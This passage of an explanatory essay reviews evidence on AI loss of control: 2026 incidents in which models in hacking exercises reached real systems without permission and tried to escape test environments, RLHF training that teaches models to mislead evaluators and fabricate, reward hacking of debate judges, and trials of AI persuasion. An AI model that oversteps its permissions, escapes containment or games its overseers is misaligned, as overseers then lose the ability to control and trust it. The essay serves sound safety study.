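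Anthropic traced part of the problem to Mythos 5's training. It had left out some exercises that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. Its employees also found the version without them much more usable. A comparison version trained with more of these exercises scored 2.8 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale, while Mythos 5 scored 4.1. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. The choice is a small example of the situation Carlsmith's alignment premise describes, in which the less aligned system is more attractive to deploy.

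Another way to separate the explanations is to correct the model's information and see whether it stops. Opus 4.7 mostly did. It had identified the company as real but assumed it had permission. In replays, it acted against the company's system 69% of the time. The rate fell to 23% when Anthropic added a notice forbidding access, and to zero when the operator's instructions forbade it. Opus 4.7 was reckless not to check, but much of its behaviour seems to have depended on a mistaken assumption.

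Mythos 5 responded differently. When the model was about to commit to its plan, Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead in about 45% of replays, as often as before. It abandoned the plan completely only when a message stated outright that it had reached the public internet. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when the reminder was the latest message, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

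These results suggest that both explanations are partly right. People mistakenly gave the models an opportunity, and Mythos 5 in particular tended to resolve its doubts in favour of continuing. But the replays began partway through runs that were already going wrong, and Anthropic relied heavily on AI to grade the results. In the simulated exercises, models that concluded their surroundings were fake were correct.

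Better evidence would come from ordinary work on real systems, where the permissions are clear and the model has accurate information. Unauthorised actions should be very rare there if the incidents were only configuration errors, but should continue, at rates that vary between models, if the incidents reflect a tendency in the models themselves. Anthropic has some evidence of such a tendency outside hacking exercises, from simulated software and data tasks that could not be completed inside the test environment. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

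Even if this is a disposition, it is not yet a desire for power. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an account so it could publish its package, and it looked for money to pay for one. Nobody had told it to get money, so this was an instrumental goal of the kind Omohundro predicted. But the model stopped looking once it found a free alternative, whereas a system that wanted resources for many possible purposes would have had reason to continue.

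### How close this came to loss of control

The incidents provide the most evidence about capability, the first of the three conditions for loss of control. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that long-term autonomous operation was "not yet feasible". They wrote that agents reliably failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. In Anthropic's incidents, models worked for 10 to 34 hours at a time. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions and found ways around repeated obstacles. The review drew on research published before December 2025. The Opus 4.6 break-in happened the month before the review came out, but nobody knew about it yet.

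The incidents also make outdated the review's finding that such behaviour usually fails in basic ways or is detected. Its broader conclusion, that systems could not yet cause a loss of control, still holds for these cases. Anthropic's models used only basic methods to break in. None copied itself elsewhere or had to defeat people trying to stop it.

The evidence of a propensity to undermine control is weaker. The Claude models ignored the possible harm to outsiders, but they did not act against their developer's ability to correct them. OpenAI's models came closer, because they broke through a barrier meant to contain them. They also created their own opportunity, the third condition, whereas the Claude models got theirs from a mistake.

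None of these incidents was a loss of control under the international definition, because regaining control was easy. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs that its models might have reached the internet. The difficulty was noticing the incidents, which took months.

The 2026 incidents are deviations, the mildest of three degrees of loss of control on a scale that Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research proposed. The next degree, bounded loss of control, begins at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure based on the level at which the US government treats a cyberattack on data as a national event. Nothing reported about the incidents comes near that level, or near strict loss of control, the most severe degree.

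Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage to rate how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop, so an incident that does little economic damage automatically counts as easy to stop. The scale is therefore a poor guide to incidents that do little damage but go unnoticed for months. A model that behaved the same way inside a power grid or a bank could do much more harm before anyone found out.

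### What developers did next

The Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta that such misconfigurations were "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and called for federal standards for testing and containment. Anthropic has changed its testing and training.

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how misaligned Mythos 5 was. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and could not be solved within its limits. It has since added such an exercise, along with monitors that halt a test or training run when a model probes its boundaries or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Outside companies must also meet new requirements before they run unreleased models without the usual safeguards. Anthropic has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to its records and employees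 to investigate the incidents.

Anthropic has also been removing training exercises that a model could pass by cheating, and believes this helped its newer models do better than Mythos 5 in the simulations. But models often suspect they are being tested, which weakens evidence from simulations. They may behave better than they would in real use, or worse if they think nothing is at stake.

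## Whether people can check the claims of a system that knows more than they do

Anthropic's investigators could test their models' explanations of the 2026 incidents because they understood the exercises well and had full records of them. People supervising a system that knew much more than they did would often be unable to test its claims. A common method of training chatbots may also reward a system for making those claims convincing.

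### What training on approval rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a form of post-training, the stage that comes after a model has learned from text and shapes how it answers. People rate or compare the model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is then trained to give answers that score highly. The training therefore rewards answers that people would approve of, which are mostly correct when people can tell whether an answer is correct. When they can't, a convincing wrong answer scores as well as a right one and may be easier to produce. One familiar result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

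Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people could judge the outputs of small models on two tasks. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers paid people to judge each model's outputs from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with a bonus for correct verdicts. Evaluators had three minutes per question, with access to the passage, and ten minutes per program, which they could run on their own tests.

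| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, rewarded by a model of how people judge such arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, rewarded by a model of chatbot users' general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

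After training, people approved of the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the models were barely more accurate. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The trained models invented more believable evidence and contradicted themselves less when defending a wrong answer. Their programs became harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators thought to write.

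The study by Wen and colleagues is far from proof that ordinary training teaches models to mislead, though researchers often cited it as proof. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports what they consider major bugs in the study's code. In the question task, the software cut the passages so short during training that the model usually could not have worked out the answer, and the reward model did not see the passage at all. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll fixed this for one of the three set-ups, accuracy rose along with the reward, but they did not repeat the part with human evaluators. Wen and colleagues reply that real supervisors cannot read a long source to check every answer either. That is a fair point about the reward model, but the model being trained also lacked information that a system that knew more than people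 would have.

In later experiments, the model sometimes had the facts. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a small model that advised shoppers, before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. When the model had no information about a feature the shopper wanted, the share of answers claiming that the product had it rose from 20.9% to 84.5% after training. When the model had information that the feature was missing, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to measure how likely the model rated each claim to be true. They concluded that training had done little to confuse the model about the facts and had mainly made its claims depend less on its estimates. Shoppers gave their ratings before they could discover the truth, so ratings given a month after the purchase might have taught the model something quite different.

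Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, rewarded small models almost entirely for changing a listener's mind. The models played prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, and another AI model played the juror. When the juror started out sceptical, training the smaller model raised the juror's average final belief in favour of conviction from 59% to 96%. It also raised the number of fabricated claims from about one per trial to more than six. Sound logical arguments also persuaded the juror, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrications. Some of the fabrications were probably errors, because the trained models also became worse at recognising their own inventions when the researchers asked.

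Wei and colleagues' best remedy combined guidance on honest methods, a few honest examples and a penalty for misaligned tactics such as fabrication. To apply the penalty, another model compared each claim with a fixed list of evidence from the trial. People will have no such list when they ask a superintelligence about a new disease or an enemy's intentions.

### Debate before a less informed judge

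One proposal for such cases is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues put forward in 2018. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a less informed judge decides who wins. The judge only has to recognise a flaw in an argument once the opponent has pointed it out, rather than find it alone. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than the truth against an equally able opponent.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters, not the judges, could read the story. Each debater made three arguments of up to 150 words, and software marked the quotations that appeared in the text. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser. The researchers assigned this adviser the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

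People chose the right answer 60% of the time without help, 78% with one adviser and 88% with a debate. The figures for AI judges were 48%, 54% and 76%. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more. When they made the single adviser more persuasive, AI judges became less accurate.

This is encouraging, but the judges in this experiment could have understood the story if they had been given it, and the marked quotations gave them something to rely on without trusting either debater. Checking is harder when the judge has all the information and still cannot work out the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and logic puzzles, with one model proposing a solution and a critic agreeing or disagreeing.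 The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that counts both kinds of error, and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was clearly better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, the judge tended to summarise the criticism as testimony instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to tell whether these conditions or the models' general ability explain the results.

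Debate may do more good during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked about two percentage points higher, at 74.7%, and stayed near that level. This stability matters more than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and so cannot stop the training there.

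The critic could write at most 150 words, however. In early trials without a limit, its critiques kept getting longer, and it won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's bias toward longer critiques. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to this kind of gaming unless designers restrict the players. But the word limit also keeps an honest critic from fully explaining a complicated error.

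People often misjudge unfamiliar scientific claims even after reading a debate about them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on topics that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a mistaken belief. Reading a debate raised the share of people who picked the true statement from two options from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser brought no improvement. On a related point that the debate had not covered, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. Results for AI judges were mixed. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

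Rhetoric can also sway a judge's verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people judge debates about who had committed a crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: extra length, needless jargon, logical fallacies, or a framing designed to fix the judge's first impression. The tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical trick might have a smaller effect. They also didn't test debates in which both sides used tricks, which might have cancelled out some of the effect.

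Debate therefore seems to help more when judges can verify part of what they hear than when they have to go by how it sounds. It cannot correct an error that both debaters share. It also would not expose a lie if neither debater gained by exposing it, which could happen if two copies of a misaligned system preferred the same outcome.

### Why no program can check every program for harm

A mechanical check would avoid the weaknesses of a judge, but Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will harm people.

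Their proof builds on the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always do this correctly. If one could, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop, and then does the opposite of what was predicted, so either prediction would be wrong.

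The proof about harm then takes four steps.

1. Suppose there is a checker, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and always predicts correctly whether program R will harm people when it runs on input D.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then carries out some harmful action.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful action only if T stops. It therefore harms people if T stops on I, and otherwise does not.
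4. Applying the checker to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T stops on I. Since this would work for every T and I, it would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. The proof applies whether or not the programs are intelligent. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to AGI and concludes that no verifier can certify safe behaviour over every possible input. It also argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that a system could be safe even if a given formal framework contained no proof of its safety.

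Both results are about methods that must work for every program, but developers only need one that works for their own. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, which anyone can predict. Similarly, people proved Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Developers could also use a checker that rejects any program without a valid proof of safety. It would reject some safe programs but never approve one that broke the formal definition of safety, and neither result rules out such a checker.

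Developers who wanted such a proof would have to plan for it when designing the system. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no one can test an arbitrary AI for alignment, but point out that a system could be built entirely from operations already proved to be aligned. They would also require the system always to stop after a finite number of steps. The 2026 paper sets aside structural properties, which a checker can decide, because safety is about behaviour, but a program's structure can guarantee behaviour. For example, a program with no loops that never calls itself is certain to stop, provided each of its instructions does.

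Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence would have to be able to run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world, because a more restricted machine could not help with problems such as epidemics and poverty. CSER answers that engineers could build a very capable system that does not run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, but that does not make people unpredictable in principle.

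CSER is right about what the theorem implies, but that brings us little closer to proving a real system safe. Training produces a network of billions of numbers, not an assembly of parts with proven functions. A proof would also need a precise definition, in a programming language, of preventing harm. Alfonseca and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that someone can write one. If harm included misleading people, the definition would have to cover statements that are each true but leave a false impression.

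### What mathematicians can accept without trusting the AI

In mathematics, people can often state exactly what they want proved. *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes how far AI has advanced the subject. On October 6, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Under the usual assumption that P and NP differ, the conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, no fast method can give even slightly better approximations than the standard ones. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

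The proof comes with a version in Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs as computer code. A small program at the core of Lean checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. Even if an AI system found the proof by a method that nobody understands, or was trying to deceive its users, the proof would pass only if every step was valid. Turing's result does not rule this out, because Lean only has to check the proof it is given, not find a proof or settle every question.

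People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intend. In Lean, for instance, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, which can't be negative. Someone who forgets this can write a statement that looks right but means something else. A theorem can also include an assumption that nothing satisfies, which makes it true but applicable to nothing. Lean would accept proofs of both. An AI system that wrote the statement as well as the proof could introduce such an error by accident or on purpose.

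This is manageable for a famous conjecture, because the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, and many experts know what they should say. It would be much harder for a new theory in which an AI system had also written hundreds of the definitions, since readers would have no earlier version to compare them with.

People may understand a result poorly even when it is correct. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the conference's experimental rules for 2027, authors may use AI, but each submission needs a video in which one of them explains the work, and nobody may submit more than five papers. Even with these rules, the public list showed 1,665 submissions in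 November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two conferences.

Mathematicians can safely use a theorem that none of them understands if the proof checker Lean has verified its proof. But without understanding it, they would struggle to judge which problem to work on next, or to notice that a definition failed to capture the intended idea. They might also come to rely on AI for those decisions, which Lean cannot check.

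### Which other questions allow a check

Mathematical proofs are easy to check because people can agree beforehand on exactly what would count as success, and because checking a proof takes much less work than finding one. Few questions in medicine, law or politics meet both conditions, though many have parts that people can check separately.

Medicine is the field that comes closest to letting people check an AI system's claims without sharing its knowledge. If a system proposes a drug, a randomised trial can measure the drug's effect even if nobody trusts or understands the system's reasoning. But the trial may take years and measures an average effect across patients, while a doctor may have to decide about one patient today. A biopsy or the later course of an illness can confirm a diagnosis, but nobody can observe how the same patient would have done on a different treatment. Whether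 a few extra months of life are worth severe side effects depends on what the patient values.

Anyone with access to court records can check whether a case exists and whether a quotation from it is accurate. Checking whether a lawyer has left out opposing cases is harder, because it requires searching the cases the lawyer did not cite. A court can use its authority to settle which side wins, but no independent test shows that it read the law correctly. A judge who had relied on the same AI system as the lawyers would provide little additional check on their claims.

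Some political questions are easy to check, and others are impossible to check. People can look up how a legislator voted or what a bill contains. They can sometimes test a forecast, if the forecaster commits to it in advance and the event comes soon enough. But when a country adopts a policy, no one can observe what would have happened without it, so economists can dispute its effects for decades. People would still disagree about how to weigh liberty against security even if they all accepted the same facts. Kenton and colleagues name such value judgments, along with open-ended research and summaries of long documents, as tasks for which trainers have no set of correct answers to check against.

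An answer can mislead even when every statement in it is accurate. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, debaters could defend a wrong answer with genuine quotations, and the judge needed the opponent to supply what those debaters had left out. Liang and colleagues found that training on approval also increased the use of true statements to mislead.

The claims that matter most for control are among the hardest to check. A claim that a system will behave well once it has more access is a prediction about circumstances that have not yet arisen, and the system may have a stake in the answer. If the system advises a government that it is too dangerous to delay responding to a rival's AI programme, the government may have to act before it can find out whether the advice was right.

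### When it is reasonable to defer

People often defer to doctors and engineers whose reasoning they can't check, so trusting an AI system isn't unreasonable just because they can't check it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers two views of how to treat a system that is reliably better than its user in some field. One view, called preemptionism, is that the system's verdict should replace the user's own reasons. The other is that the user should treat the verdict as a strong reason and weigh it with the rest.

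The case for replacement rests on track records. Suppose an AI system gets 95% of yes-or-no diagnoses right, a doctor gets 80% right, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 23% of all cases, with the system right in 19% and the doctor right in 4%. A doctor who always follows their own view when they disagree will be right in 80% of all cases, and one who always defers will be right in 95%. Overruling the system helps only if the doctor can pick out cases where it is more likely to be wrong than right.

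Doctors can sometimes do this, because they may know something about the patient that the system did not take into account. Lange prefers the second view for this reason, and also because opaque systems give few outward signs of failure and people who stop using their own judgment may lose it. Lange argues that a user should normally defer to the system, but hold back when the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable, when there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when the user has a relevant reason that the system probably did not consider.

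Users need considerable knowledge to apply these conditions. Someone must have looked for the bias, and agreement between two AI systems is weak evidence if they had similar training. People may also think far too often that they have noticed something the system missed. But the condition about proven fields does set a limit. A track record comes from questions whose answers someone could check, so a system's success at diagnosis or mathematics is weak evidence that its advice on foreign policy is good. The evidence is even weaker if the system could gain from misleading people about foreign policy but had nothing to gain from misleading them on the earlier questions.

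Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that language models are not authorities. In their view, a model holds no beliefs and only continues text in statistically likely ways, and larger models sound more convincing without knowing more. They warn that a fluent answer gives people the feeling of knowing something without the work of judging it.

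Their warning about fluency fits the experiments on approval and debate, but their claim about knowledge is harder to reconcile with new proofs of open conjectures. Lange's argument also doesn't require a model to have beliefs, because a user can reasonably rely on anything that is dependably right, such as a thermometer. And if models had nothing like beliefs, it would be hard to interpret the finding by Liang and colleagues that training widened the gap between a model's estimates and its claims. Sceptics can answer that those estimates are just more text prediction. Whether to act on an answer depends on how often such answers are right and whether the model has an incentive to give false ones.

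Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue in *AI as Part of Self* that AI now takes over the weighing of evidence itself, whereas earlier tools took over narrower tasks such as calculation. They warn that people who hand over this work without any structure may lose the ability to assess sources and notice errors. To keep that ability, doctors and others may need to continue making judgments that a machine could make better, and accept some avoidable mistakes so that they can still catch the machine's.

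## Trials of how far AI can change people's beliefs

People who cannot check an AI system's claims can still refuse to believe them. Whether they keep refusing depends on how persuasive the system is, and many people who worry about loss of control expect it to be very persuasive.

### The AI-box games and later warnings

Some people had proposed keeping a dangerous AI sealed inside a computer, where it could communicate with its makers only by text. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought an AI much smarter than people would talk someone into letting it out, and in 2002 he tried to show this with a role-play. He played the AI in a private chat, and someone who thought this was impossible played the gatekeeper. Each game lasted at least two hours. A gatekeeper who held out would win $10 in the first game and $20 in the second, but both let the AI out. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*,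 Yudkowsky reports that he played three more games after people offered him much higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

The games prove very little about AI. Both players were human, and the gatekeepers knew that releasing the "AI" would hurt nobody. The players kept the conversations secret, so outsiders cannot tell which argument worked or whether a gatekeeper gave in to help make the point. The rules Yudkowsky wrote down after the second game also favour the AI. The gatekeeper has to decide alone, and if the AI offers a cure for cancer, the person playing the AI decides whether the cure works. A real overseer could ask colleagues and test the cure. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". At most, they show that some people who cannot imagine an argument that would change their mind can still be persuaded.

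Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, makes a similar prediction about real systems. *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’* (Hogg, 2023) quotes him as saying that AI will be very good at convincing people because it will have learned from every novel ever written and all of Machiavelli's books. In *AI Is the Next Industrial Revolution*, Hinton (2025) wrote that people will be unable to turn off an AI much smarter than they are because "it will persuade us not to".

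Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, expected gradual improvement both in tools such as chatbots, recommendation algorithms and software that coaches a human persuader, and in defences against them. He predicted "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one", meaning that society would get somewhat worse at working out what is true. He thought even that would matter, because people would be slower to notice and solve other problems, including dangerous AI.

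An AI might have a large influence on people's beliefs even without unusual skill at persuasion. Partners and close friends probably affect people's views more than advertisements do, largely because people spend so much time with them. Someone who talked to an AI assistant for hours every day might come to trust it the way they trust a close friend.

Hinton's prediction requires an AI that can overcome determined resistance, while Kokotajlo's requires only a modest advantage over other sources of information, repeated across millions of people. Nearly all the experiments so far are relevant to Kokotajlo's prediction.

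### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) describes three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. The researchers told 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model for an average of nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as how much higher these participants' average final rating was than that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

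A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people's views by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message by the same model. The researchers then varied how they built and instructed the models.

| What the researchers varied | Change in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | +1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of the same size but with different post-training | +3.5 |
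| Picking each reply with a second model that predicts persuasion (open models) | +2.3 |
| The same method with leading commercial models | +0.6 |
| Training a model to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations | +0.3, possibly chance |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | +2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | +0.4 |

The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made a small open model at least as persuasive as OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without the permission of any large AI company.

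The models in these experiments were only slightly more persuasive when given a participant's age, politics and reasons for holding a view. Public fears about digital persuasion have often centred on this kind of personalisation, especially since the data company Cambridge Analytica claimed to have targeted voters individually in 2016.

Psychological techniques also did worse than expected. Appealing to the listener's moral values and "deep canvassing" (a sympathetic conversation about personal experience) were both less persuasive than the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The instruction to provide information worked best. On average, each additional checkable claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. Persuading people with information is quite different from the Machiavellian skill that Hinton describes.

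However, many of those claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 of them, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the accurate share of its claims dropped from 78% to 62%. The newer GPT-4o was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive version. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among those who disagreed at the start. They estimate that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

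The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one large model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but did not persuade people any better. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims gave no extra advantage once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Perhaps models make more errors when they try to produce as many claims as possible. Whatever the reason, a developer could make a model less truthful by making it more persuasive. In Wei and colleagues' Old Bailey experiment, rewarding models for changing a juror's mind also increased fabrication.

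### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, which those earlier experiments did not. In four further experiments, humans and AIs tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. Nobody told these people whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The AI persuaders included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Three of the experiments measured opinions on ten UK policy questions, and the fourth measured donations.

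| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of an online panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |

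The best experts could win up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues for everyone and did about eight hours of paid research before they started. For the coaching, they spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see which of their own conversations had worked and what the AI would have said in their place. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement in persuasion was small enough to be due to chance. No individual in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group the human came from.

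The AI's lead came largely from speed. It sent an average of 294 words within a second, while the debaters sent 54 words after about a minute and a half. The researchers therefore ran another version in which the AI had to write about as slowly and briefly as a debater. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Even then, it matched some of the world's best debaters, who had trained against it. But nothing in the result suggests a special power over human minds. The software also stopped participants from pasting prepared text, which may have made human persuaders slower than they would be in ordinary life.

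Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people felt they had learned as much from them, which is more worrying than the size of the lead. People were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were wrong (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

In the donation experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from the same firm, which had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. People could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21p, while talking to a canvasser raised it by less than 7p.

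Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the results "definitive" in issue 462 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (2026). They are strong evidence about typed conversations between strangers, but a speech, a meeting or a message from a trusted friend might work differently. The effects also faded. In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the opinion experiments replied, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When people from the donation experiment received another £1, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

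In the earlier experiments published in *Science*, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained at a follow-up one month later. The two follow-ups suggest that a single conversation leaves a noticeable change for weeks and a small one for months.

### Petitions, adverts and differences between models

A changed opinion matters less if people don't act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to talk to a model about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

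The models and strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across the 15 conditions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05. In the second experiment, providing facts about the issue was the best strategy for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The best strategy for getting signatures raised signing by 23.7 points. It let the model mix facts with emotional appeals, concrete plans, small initial commitments and other techniques.

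The researchers' explanation is that the conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, and produced signatures mainly among people who had. Political campaigns make a similar distinction between winning over opponents and turning out supporters. Experiments that measure only opinions, which make up most of the research, are therefore a poor guide to what AI can get people to do.

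Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with political campaign adverts. An experiment with 12,988 participants measured support for offering in-state college tuition to immigrants who are in the US illegally. Talking to a chatbot raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for watching a campaign-style video. The video lasted a minute at most, while the chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words over seven turns, so part of the chatbot's advantage may come from the extra time and attention.

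The differences between models were smaller than the difference between chatbots and video. On immigration, Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect, at 22.4 points, and Grok 4 the smallest, at 18.8. Chen and colleagues also tested the instruction that had worked best in the *Science* experiments, which was to use facts and evidence. It slightly increased the effect of three models but reduced GPT-4.1's from 17.1 points to 12.7. The benefit of this instruction therefore depends partly on the model, and a test of one model may not predict the results for another.

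### From a changed opinion to control over belief

A 13-point shift after 15 minutes is large for political persuasion. But it is far from determining what people believe, and the experiments made persuasion easier than it usually is.

The researchers paid people about £12 an hour to hold these conversations. A real campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot. If one voter in a hundred did so, and the AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points by polling day, the average change across all voters would be about 0.02 points. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people a message reaches usually varies far more than how persuasive it is.

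This objection is weaker for general-purpose assistants, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company that wanted to influence these users would not need to buy their attention.

Most of these results also come from single conversations. An assistant that talked to someone every day could renew an effect before it faded, and might strengthen it. It could also run out of new arguments or make the person suspicious. Which of these happens matters more than whether an AI can beat a debater in 14 minutes, but nobody has yet run an experiment long enough to find out.

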